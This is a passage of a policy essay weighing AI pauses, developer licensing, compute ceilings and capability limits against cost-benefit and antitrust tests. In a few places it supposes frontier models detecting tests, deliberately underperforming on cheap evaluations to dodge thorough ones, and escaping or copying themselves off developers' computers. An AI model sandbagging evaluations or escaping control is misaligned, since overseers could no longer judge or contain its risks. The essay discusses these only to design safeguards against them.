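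A pause by the United States alone raises the same problem on a larger scale. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to worries about China by saying that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, such as the chip export controls he favours. If he is right, a national pause can pass the consistency test as long as it is shorter than the country's lead. A longer pause would let developers it doesn't cover take the lead.

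A pause by all leading developers avoids this if each can check that the others have stopped. Anthropic's conditions are that several well-resourced companies in several countries stop on the same terms, and that the agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. No such agreement exists. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. A worldwide pause is also the kind most likely to cause conflict over enforcement, so it meets the requirements only if enforcing it does not depend on attacking nuclear powers.

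### The antitrust dispute

American competition law makes it harder for companies to choose the version of a pause that meets the requirements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement, including many between competitors to limit output, without considering any justification. A coordinated pause looks like one of these, because rival companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell certain products.

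Felstead explains the legal risk with a scheme designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, other developers pause work on similar models, and they all resume once they meet set safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact carries the most legal risk, because the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make it work are also evidence that the companies made an agreement.

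Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more lenient towards an agreement meant to prevent catastrophes that would mostly harm people outside the industry. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

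On 18 September 2026, six days after the four companies endorsed slower development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just similar statements. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. That request is consistent with the companies not having agreed on anything yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

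Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that are allowed to discuss when to release products can easily discuss prices too. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A statute would also help a pause meet Steel's test. Current law pushes companies towards pausing alone, which is the kind of pause most likely to fail. A statute would bind every developer in the country and let elected officials set the terms, though it would not bind developers abroad.

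### How long, and how much?

A fixed-term pause limits the benefits that people lose, but it protects them only until it ends, so what researchers do during it is crucial. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then. He compares the attempt to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

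Amodei uses this point to argue for slowing down, but it supports a one-year pause in training more capable models almost as well, because researchers could still study the current ones. He objects to a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and safe development is possible. The first objection is weak against a verified worldwide pause, and the second is weak against a short one.

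If the pause ends only when developers have achieved some safety result, it lasts as long as the danger does, but it may never end. Developers would find it very hard to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a system is safe when nobody has been allowed to build it. On the figures above, such a pause would fail the consistency test if it was likely to last more than five years. A legislature could instead set a term of one or two years, pay for safety research, and vote on whether to renew the pause based on the results. It would have to count the harm from all the renewals together. Otherwise it could approve ten two-year pauses, each causing 40 million deaths and each below the threshold.

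Stopping development of only the most capable systems preserves most of the benefits of AI, since hospitals, scientists and businesses can keep using and adapting existing models. Irving accepts either a pause on frontier training alone or one that also covers small-scale research into greater capabilities. The narrower pause is cheaper and less disruptive, but small experiments can still produce better training methods, which would add to the overhang. A narrow pause also needs a boundary between permitted and forbidden models, a problem it shares with ceilings on computing power.

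### Is there a cheaper measure?

Even a pause that passes the consistency test fails on efficiency if a less burdensome measure reaches the same target. Amodei's alternative is to keep building AI, with more checks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He would also add waiting periods and evaluators inside companies.

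He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that carefully built AI can also help defend against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, a pause is inefficient, because it would delay cures for years to achieve what good engineering could with delays of a few weeks or months.

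Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence, and complains that Amodei asserts the opposite without arguing for it. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop because slowing to 50 would not remove the danger.

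Häggström also estimates how much time Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period would add. He supposes that six generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, so the waits would total 84 days. The legal waiting period that Amodei proposes, 60 to 90 days, would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei thinks roughly that much extra time could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own standard his proposed law might be enough, but Anthropic's voluntary wait is far too short. These estimates assume that there are as many as six generations and that nothing else advances during the waits, assumptions that Häggström calls optimistic.

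Testing alone may not reach the target, because a dangerous model could pass by detecting that it is being tested. A pause prevents anyone from building more dangerous models while it lasts, if everyone obeys it. This advantage over testing is temporary unless safety research succeeds in the meantime. So advocates can fairly say that nobody has shown a less burdensome measure to be adequate, and opponents can fairly reply that nobody has shown a pause to be adequate either. Steel's requirement does not specify what officials should do when they are unsure which measures would work.

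The meta-rule helps a little, because it does not let a government put off the decision until it knows whether tests and safeguards are enough. One way to act under this uncertainty is to pass a law now for a pause that begins later. Developers would carry on until a model failed a specified test or did something specified in advance, such as copying itself to outside computers against instructions, and then all leading developers would have to stop. This would cost much less than an immediate pause if the trigger never came, and it would suit Decker's forecast of three safe years. Its weakness is that the warning might come too late or not at all, which is Häggström's point about the fog. (A licensing scheme would reverse the default, so that development stops unless the developer gets permission.)

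Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but he does not specify what evidence would convince him. A law with a trigger would have to specify what evidence would activate it.

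## Would licensing of AI developers meet the requirements?

Under a licensing law, doubt about an AI model's safety counts against the developer, who has to wait until an official agrees that the model is safe. Without such a law, the developer can go ahead unless someone else shows that the model is dangerous.

### What does the developer have to prove?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests asking what people have to prove and to what standard, instead of arguing over who bears the burden of proof. It also describes legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri's proposal to share the burden. A regulator would first give some evidence that an activity could do serious harm, and the company would then have to supply information to get the activity approved.

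Some invented numbers show why the standard matters so much. Suppose 5% of new frontier models are dangerous, and a test passes 90% of the safe models but also 20% of the dangerous ones. Among the models that pass, the share that is dangerous is

(5% × 20%) / (5% × 20% + 95% × 90%) ≈ 1.2%.

Among models that fail the test, the chance of danger is about 30%. If the law grants a licence whenever the chance of danger is below 10%, the test result decides which models get one. If the chance must be below one in 1,000, even models that pass the test can't qualify, so the licensing requirement amounts to a ban. If the chance only has to be below 40%, every model gets a licence, even if it fails the test, and the requirement is a formality.

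A better test would make the strict standard attainable only if it passed no more than about one in 60 dangerous models. Current tests may pass far more, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

As with pesticides, putting the burden of proof on developers gives them a reason to test their products, but that reason disappears if no result could be good enough.

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was considering an order requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the idea, he compared it to the review of medicines. "Proven safe" could refer to any of the three standards above.

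### How a medicine gets its licence

In the United States, a company takes a new medicine through these steps:

1. It tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals.
2. It sends the results and a plan for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object.
3. It gives the drug to a few dozen people to check its safety and find a dose, then to larger groups of patients, often thousands in the last trials.
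4. It applies for approval for a particular use. It has to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and the FDA judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks.
5. After approval it keeps reporting side effects, and the FDA can withdraw the drug.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, puts the typical time for all this at seven to eight years.

Companies can meet this standard because they only have to show that one fixed substance does more good than harm to one kind of patient, and they can test it on a small number of people first. If a trial goes wrong, it harms only those people.

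Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that simply copying the FDA's approval system would suit frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain and the risks may spread. A developer can change a model's training, tools or safeguards every few weeks, so the law would have to specify which changes need a new licence. A small trial is also less reassuring if the model might escape from it.

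### The proposals

OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the American think tank CSIS. Governments could license at several stages. In an example from Lawfare, a developer would need a single licence before starting work and could keep it only by meeting further requirements during training and deployment.

The campaign group ControlAI wants three tiers of licence. To train a large model, a developer would have to present detailed plans for managing its risks, including how to shut it down if it proved unacceptably dangerous. Operators of large data centres would also need a licence. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes a licence for every frontier model, with audits by certified outside groups and criminal penalties for serious breaches. Third Way's *Check Before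 Launch* would require an independent evaluation of each new frontier model before its release.

In its details, Amodei's proposal is less strict than the aircraft approval he compares it to. Under the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, developers of the most capable models would test them for four catastrophic risks, publish a risk report every six months, and regularly let an independent evaluator examine their models and conclusions. They would not have to wait for permission. An agency could step in if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

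The Senate was drafting something similar in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophe. It would also let the government block certain models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Nobody had published the bill's text at that point.

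| Proposal | What the developer provides | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Risk plans and shutdown procedures | Training cannot start |
| Brookings | Audits by certified outside groups | The model has no licence |
| Third Way | Independent evaluation of the model | Release has to wait |
| Anthropic | Tests, risk reports and outside evaluations | The developer can release |
| Senate draft | A design aimed at preventing catastrophe | The developer can apparently release |

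### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that the models could cause. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and a Code of Practice published that July explains how companies can meet them. The Code's introductory recitals refer to both proportionality and the precautionary principle. One of its measures combines the two by requiring more extensive evaluations if lighter ones give cause for concern.

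American states have taken a similar approach. California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a powerful new model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. They must also publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar structure and requires incident reports within 72 hours. CSIS found that the state bills take inconsistent approaches to outside checks. Legislators in California and New York considered compulsory third-party evaluation and then removed it, whereas Illinois kept it in SB 315.

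| Rule | Binding? | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not required by the Act itself |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Required every year |
| Federal order, June 2026 | No | Government review before release, if the developer agrees |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Each company hires an auditor |

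None of these rules makes a frontier developer wait for a licence. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the June order allows the government up to 30 days to examine a model. The order's text includes a statement that it does not create a licensing regime.

The White House Accord is an agreement between President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signatories consider it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's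 *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

This addresses one of the main fears about loss of control, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

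### Could a licence cause a catastrophe?

The harm condition used above for a pause covers 100 million deaths, or people permanently losing control of their future to AI systems or a small group. A licensing system could meet this condition in more than one way.

The rough estimate for a pause was 20 million deaths for each year that advanced AI is delayed. If every AI model took as long to approve as a medicine, a seven-year delay would mean 140 million deaths, and licensing would fail Steel's consistency test. On the same estimate, a 30-day review would mean about 1.6 million deaths. That figure is probably too high, but it is still far below the threshold.

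The delay also depends on whether training needs a licence or only release does. If only release needs one, the company can train its next model during the review, and the public gets each model 30 days late. If training needs one, the waits can add up. Over six successive models, the delay would reach 180 days, which would mean about ten million lives lost. But a licence for release comes too late to stop a model that escapes from its developer's computers during training or internal use. ControlAI's scheme deals with this danger, while Third Way's causes less delay but mostly leaves the danger unaddressed.

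Licensing would delay some defensive work. When Anthropic built a model in 2026 that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the people who maintain that software needed it before attackers had anything similar. A long review would help attackers if the suppliers of their models ignored the law. Officials could reduce this harm by letting selected defenders use a model during its review. Anthropic did much the same without a licensing law when it restricted the model's release.

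The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that politicians dislike. This would be unjust but not catastrophic by itself. The greater danger is that a government could reserve the most powerful AI for itself and its allies, then use it to stay in power. This is plausible, and secrecy would make it more so, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying a secret standard equally. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that the government planned to share its method for vetting models only with selected companies.

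The danger of favouritism would remain without a licensing law, because governments already have other powers. CSIS reports that in June the federal government used export controls to block access to two Anthropic models for people who were not American citizens. A statute with published criteria could leave less room for favouritism than such an order.

Anthropic offers several ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to sue before imposing any penalty, hold all models of equal capability to the same standard, or rely only on the listed violations and never on its own view of the risk. The last safeguard has a serious drawback, because the agency could do nothing if it knew that a qualified evaluator with full access had wrongly concluded that a model was safe.

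*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that a licensing law could also be challenged in American courts under administrative law, the Fourteenth Amendment and the First Amendment, which protects speech.

An agency may be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it regulates, especially if its experts hope to work for them. A captured agency that licenses everything fails to prevent a catastrophe but doesn't cause one, unless people rely on its approval and drop other precautions. Third Way fears that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models onto the market. One protection is to keep licensed companies liable for harm, and Anthropic says compliance should not bring immunity.

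**Entrenched incumbents.** Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, so a start-up would pay nothing at first. But the burden would fall more heavily on a company just above the threshold than on the leaders. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 5% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.5% of a $10 billion one. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that compulsory vetting would significantly harm competition and do little for security. As with a pause, weaker competition is a harm but not a catastrophe by itself.

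A licence with a short review, an attainable standard and open criteria can therefore pass the consistency test. A licence that nobody can obtain is in effect a pause, so it has to pass the same tests as a pause.

### Would something cheaper do?

Licensing also has to be the least costly way to reach the safety target, and disclosure, audits and liability all look cheaper.

Amodei used to favour disclosure. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Publishing test results would give governments the evidence to write better laws later. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. Disclosure places little burden on developers, but it prevents a catastrophe only if someone reads the report in time and can make the developer stop.

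An audit adds an independent opinion. If the invented test used earlier were applied to 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, it would catch 40 of the dangerous models and miss 10. If developers still released one in ten of the models that failed, audits alone would stop 36 dangerous models, while a licence would stop 40. The licence would also block 95 safe models and make all 1,000 wait for a decision. An audit before release, backed by a power to block models that fail, could stop the same 40 without requiring permission for the rest. None of these measures would stop the 10 dangerous models that pass the test.

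On these numbers, an audit with a power to block is more efficient than a licence when a model stays on the developer's own computers. A licence has a clear advantage when a developer wants to let people download a model, because a blocking order can't recall copies they have already downloaded. A government could require prior permission only for those releases and for training that it thinks could itself lead to a loss of control.

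Audits also have problems. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet, and that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests rating evaluators and randomly assigning the best ones in high-stakes cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI proposal for specifying how federal law would override state law much more fully than how anyone would measure the risks, set the thresholds or choose the assessors. A licensing agency would also need assessors, thresholds and ways to measure risk, so licensing wouldn't avoid these problems.

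Liability applies after harm has happened. It gives companies a good reason to avoid ordinary accidents, since they expect to pay for them. But suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. It therefore has far too little reason to be careful, even if courts work perfectly and people survive to bring claims.

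Published estimates of what frontier developers spend on compliance are hard to find, so comparisons like these are mostly guesswork. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. But these figures are for products such as software that screens job applicants, so they don't show what it would cost to test whether a frontier model can help build weapons.

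### How much testing is proportionate?

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, try to work out how much testing European law can demand. Several of them work for the Commission, including its AI Office, which supervises these models, though they write in a personal capacity. They apply the three-part test that European courts use:

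- An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about a specific risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect changes in the model's ability, and meet scientific standards of measurement.
- It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes staff time, computing power and intrusion into the company's business.
- It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information. The judgement depends on how risky the model seems and on the size of the company.

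The necessity requirement is similar to Steel's efficiency. The balancing step goes further, because it can lead a regulator to accept a less informative test if the better one is too burdensome.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which lines of code to examine. A model that fails even with this help is probably not dangerous in this way, though success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. All three can be necessary, because each provides some level of information that the others cannot provide more cheaply. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if the results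 were worrying.

Using a cheap test to decide which models need a thorough one could save a lot of money. If the cheap test cost €10,000 and the thorough one €1 million, giving both to 100 models would cost €101 million. If 80 models clearly failed the cheap test and only the other 20 took the thorough one, the cost would fall to €21 million. But this assumes that models that fail are really incapable. A model that recognised the test and deliberately did badly would avoid all the later ones. Regulators should give the thorough test to a random sample of the models that fail, and check for signs of deliberate failure.

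Mougan and colleagues say regulators should reconcile proportionality with precaution by continuing to test until they have adequate confidence in their estimate of the risk. They don't specify how much confidence is adequate, but write that choosing the right balance requires "a scientifically grounded normative judgment". The required level of confidence is again a standard of proof, and the officials who set it also decide how close the rules come to a ban.

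### Uses or models?

Some critics would rather regulate the uses of AI than the models themselves. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that case-by-case rules for particular applications would manage the risks of language models better than general rules. The same model can write poems and advise doctors, and the risk differs between these uses. A medical regulator knows how to judge the medical advice and can do so without delaying the model's other uses.

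Most of the EU AI Act already works this way. Teichmann describes its four tiers in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and strictly regulates others, such as grading exams and sorting job applications. It mainly requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and it imposes no new duties on spam filters. AEI criticises the Act for applying a framework designed for older AI systems to a different technology.

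For high-risk uses, someone also has to decide how much risk may remain. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) objected to the Commission's draft, which would have made providers reduce risk "as far as possible". They preferred the European Parliament's version, which allowed for reasonableness and for weighing costs against benefits. Teichmann reads the final Act as requiring providers to reduce risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate. If that reading is right, the Act limits the cost of safety, which Steel's efficiency requirement doesn't do.

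Rules about uses are probably the cheaper way to deal with unfair hiring software or bad medical advice, but they are much weaker against catastrophes. Someone who wants to start an epidemic will not obey a rule against using AI for it, and a model that escapes from its developer isn't being used for anything. The developer can add safeguards once, before millions of people have access, whereas a regulator of uses would have to find the one user in a million who intends mass murder.

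The reply supports a few rules for the most capable models and ordinary regulation of uses for everything else, which is roughly how the EU divides the task. It doesn't justify licensing every model, since most could never cause a catastrophe. But a legislature has to identify the most capable models before anyone has tested them, so most of the laws and proposals go by the size of the training run, the size of the company, or both.

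## Would limits on the scaling of AI models meet the requirements?

Lawmakers who want to identify dangerous models in advance mostly count training operations, because a developer knows roughly how many a training run will take before it starts. A ceiling forbids runs above a certain size, such as the limit of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty of November 2025. A threshold allows larger runs but attaches duties to them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26. Some companies also set their own limits by promising certain safeguards once their models reach a dangerous capability, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them.

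A badly placed ceiling does more harm than a badly placed threshold, because a harmless model that exceeds a threshold only requires its developer to write some unnecessary reports, while nobody gets a model that exceeds a ceiling. So a ceiling needs a much closer link between operations and danger, at least if Randall is right that drastic remedies require better evidence.

### Does computing power track the danger?

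Among models built by similar methods, the computing power used in training is a fairly good guide to capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about the same amount of capability on that scale.

The link between training compute and capability is much weaker when methods differ. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Under California's definition, a model trained with less compute than that is not a frontier model, even if it is the most capable in the world.

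backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, replies that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. That is the right question, but legislators did not choose 10^26 by answering it. The figure goes back to an American executive order of October 2023, when nobody had built a model that large.

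### How quickly does a limit go stale?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimate how fast with a simple equation:

capability = k × log(operations) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Measured within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the methods stayed the same, k averaged 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

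At that rate, after two years developers could stay under a fixed ceiling of 10^26 operations and train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start, 36 times the ceiling. A model that would have needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would also have needed fewer than 10^24 three years later.

The estimate is very uncertain. The data fit anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, depending on which Llama family the value of k comes from. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

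| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a ceiling of 10^26 allows after two years, in today's operations | Ceiling that would hold capability constant after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Legislators could lower the ceiling every year to compensate. But if they cut it sixfold a year and the true yearly gain is threefold, the ceiling will be four times too low after two years and will forbid models they meant to allow. If the true gain is sixtyfold, it will be a hundred times too high. A lower ceiling also covers more people. Inspectors can watch a few dozen huge data centres, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that even a threefold yearly gain lets about 1,000 chips do what took 10,000 two years before.

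Training a restricted model may eventually take too few chips for inspectors to find. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.3 × 10^22 a year. If the number of operations needed to train a given model fell sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^22 after five years, so one chip could train it in a year. This may be too pessimistic, since Ho and colleagues warn that the rate could differ between large and small runs. Still, *The Closing Window* concludes that continued progress would probably make limits based on compute unworkable at some point.

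A fixed ceiling could still slow progress. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, and with compute held constant, better methods alone would have added about 0.3. So a ceiling might cut the speed of progress roughly in half, or by less if developers moved the chips they could no longer use for large runs into research on better methods. This might satisfy a government that wants a slowdown, but it would not satisfy one that wants to keep AI below some level of capability, because AI would still reach that level later.

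An outdated threshold is a smaller problem than an outdated ceiling, because officials can use the count as a quick first filter and then look more closely. The AI Act takes this approach. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that does pose one. The Commission can also change the threshold as methods improve. A ceiling could have similar exceptions, but if officials decide case by case which large models to allow, the ceiling becomes a licensing system.

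### What should a limit measure instead?

A limit could account for better methods by counting effective compute, which treats them as if they were extra chips. The 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy used this measure, calling for a thorough assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or a trained model had received six months of improvements. With sixfold yearly gains, better methods alone would reach the fourfold threshold about every nine months. But effective compute depends on an estimate of those gains, and estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold, so a legal limit based on it would be just as uncertain.

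In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on measurements closer to capability, including perplexity. Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better, and researchers often express this loss as perplexity. A perplexity of four means the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

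A limit on loss does not become outdated as a limit on compute does, because a better pretraining method lowers the loss and so brings the model closer to the limit. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes three other problems in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. One is that loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, when reinforcement learning rewards it for solving problems and following instructions. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan illustrates this with some of OpenAI's older models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

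Companies could also cheat. Kaplan thinks a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly but could be as dangerous as any other model. Larsen et al. still think the limit would do some good as part of a larger scheme.

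Kaplan's third objection is the most serious under Steel's consistency test. If a rule limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. So the limit could make a loss of control more likely through a mechanism about as well supported as the one behind the original threat. The limit passes the test only if developers also limit, or at least closely monitor, what happens after pretraining.

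Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures track the danger more closely, but overall capability is still an average. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their general scores predicted, and worse on one involving images. A model could similarly be mediocre on average but extremely good at designing viruses, so a limit on overall capability would have to be combined with separate limits on the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

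Unlike a count of operations, all these measures give a result only once the model exists. This drawback matters a great deal if the danger comes from training the model, but little if it comes from releasing it.

| What the limit measures | Can officials apply it before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Yes | Better methods make it obsolete |
| Pretraining loss | Partly, from forecasts | Misses reinforcement learning and is easy to fake |
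| Capability of the finished model | No | A model may do badly on purpose |
| Share of computing power spent on capabilities research | Yes | Companies may mislabel their work |

The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which describes a scheme that would limit the share of a company's chips used to make AI more capable. In its illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Unlike a ceiling on single runs, this limit would also slow the search for the better methods that make such ceilings outdated. It should be a fairly efficient way to do so, since customers keep the models they already have and may be able to use them more.

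Its weak point is how jobs are classified. A company would log what every chip did, but somebody would have to decide whether a job such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably is safety work or capabilities research. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they think stronger audits could reduce the error to about 6%. Anthropic already publishes how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with the share of its AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee its agents.

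### One model or the whole series?

Suppose a government requires precautions whenever an activity carries at least a 1% chance of catastrophe. A developer wants to train a model that carries a 0.2% chance, and the government allows it. It allows the next one for the same reason, and the one after that. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty such steps ends in catastrophe is

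1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 9.5%.

The government has accepted more than nine times the risk at which it meant to act, without breaking its own rule once.

In *Time for Caution* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma discusses such cases of cumulative risk and argues that a precautionary principle gives no guidance until someone chooses its scope, meaning the set of choices it applies to. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies this argument to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025). If officials consider one model at a time, the principle will probably support going ahead, because the benefits are large and the added risk is tiny. If they consider all the models together, it will probably support caution. Officials also will not notice a point at which to stop, because the threshold is vague and no single model seems to make the difference.

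Stefánsson proves that if a rule has a threshold for catastrophic risk and allows some trade-offs below it, a regulator can find each of a set of chemicals acceptable and the whole set unacceptable. This can happen even if the chemicals don't interact, because the small risks add up. Interactions can cause the same problem, since an official who tests two harmless chemicals separately will miss that they are poisonous when mixed. To rule the problem out, the regulator would have to consider at once every chemical for which anyone will ever seek approval, which Stefánsson calls obviously infeasible. It is even less feasible for AI models that nobody has designed yet.

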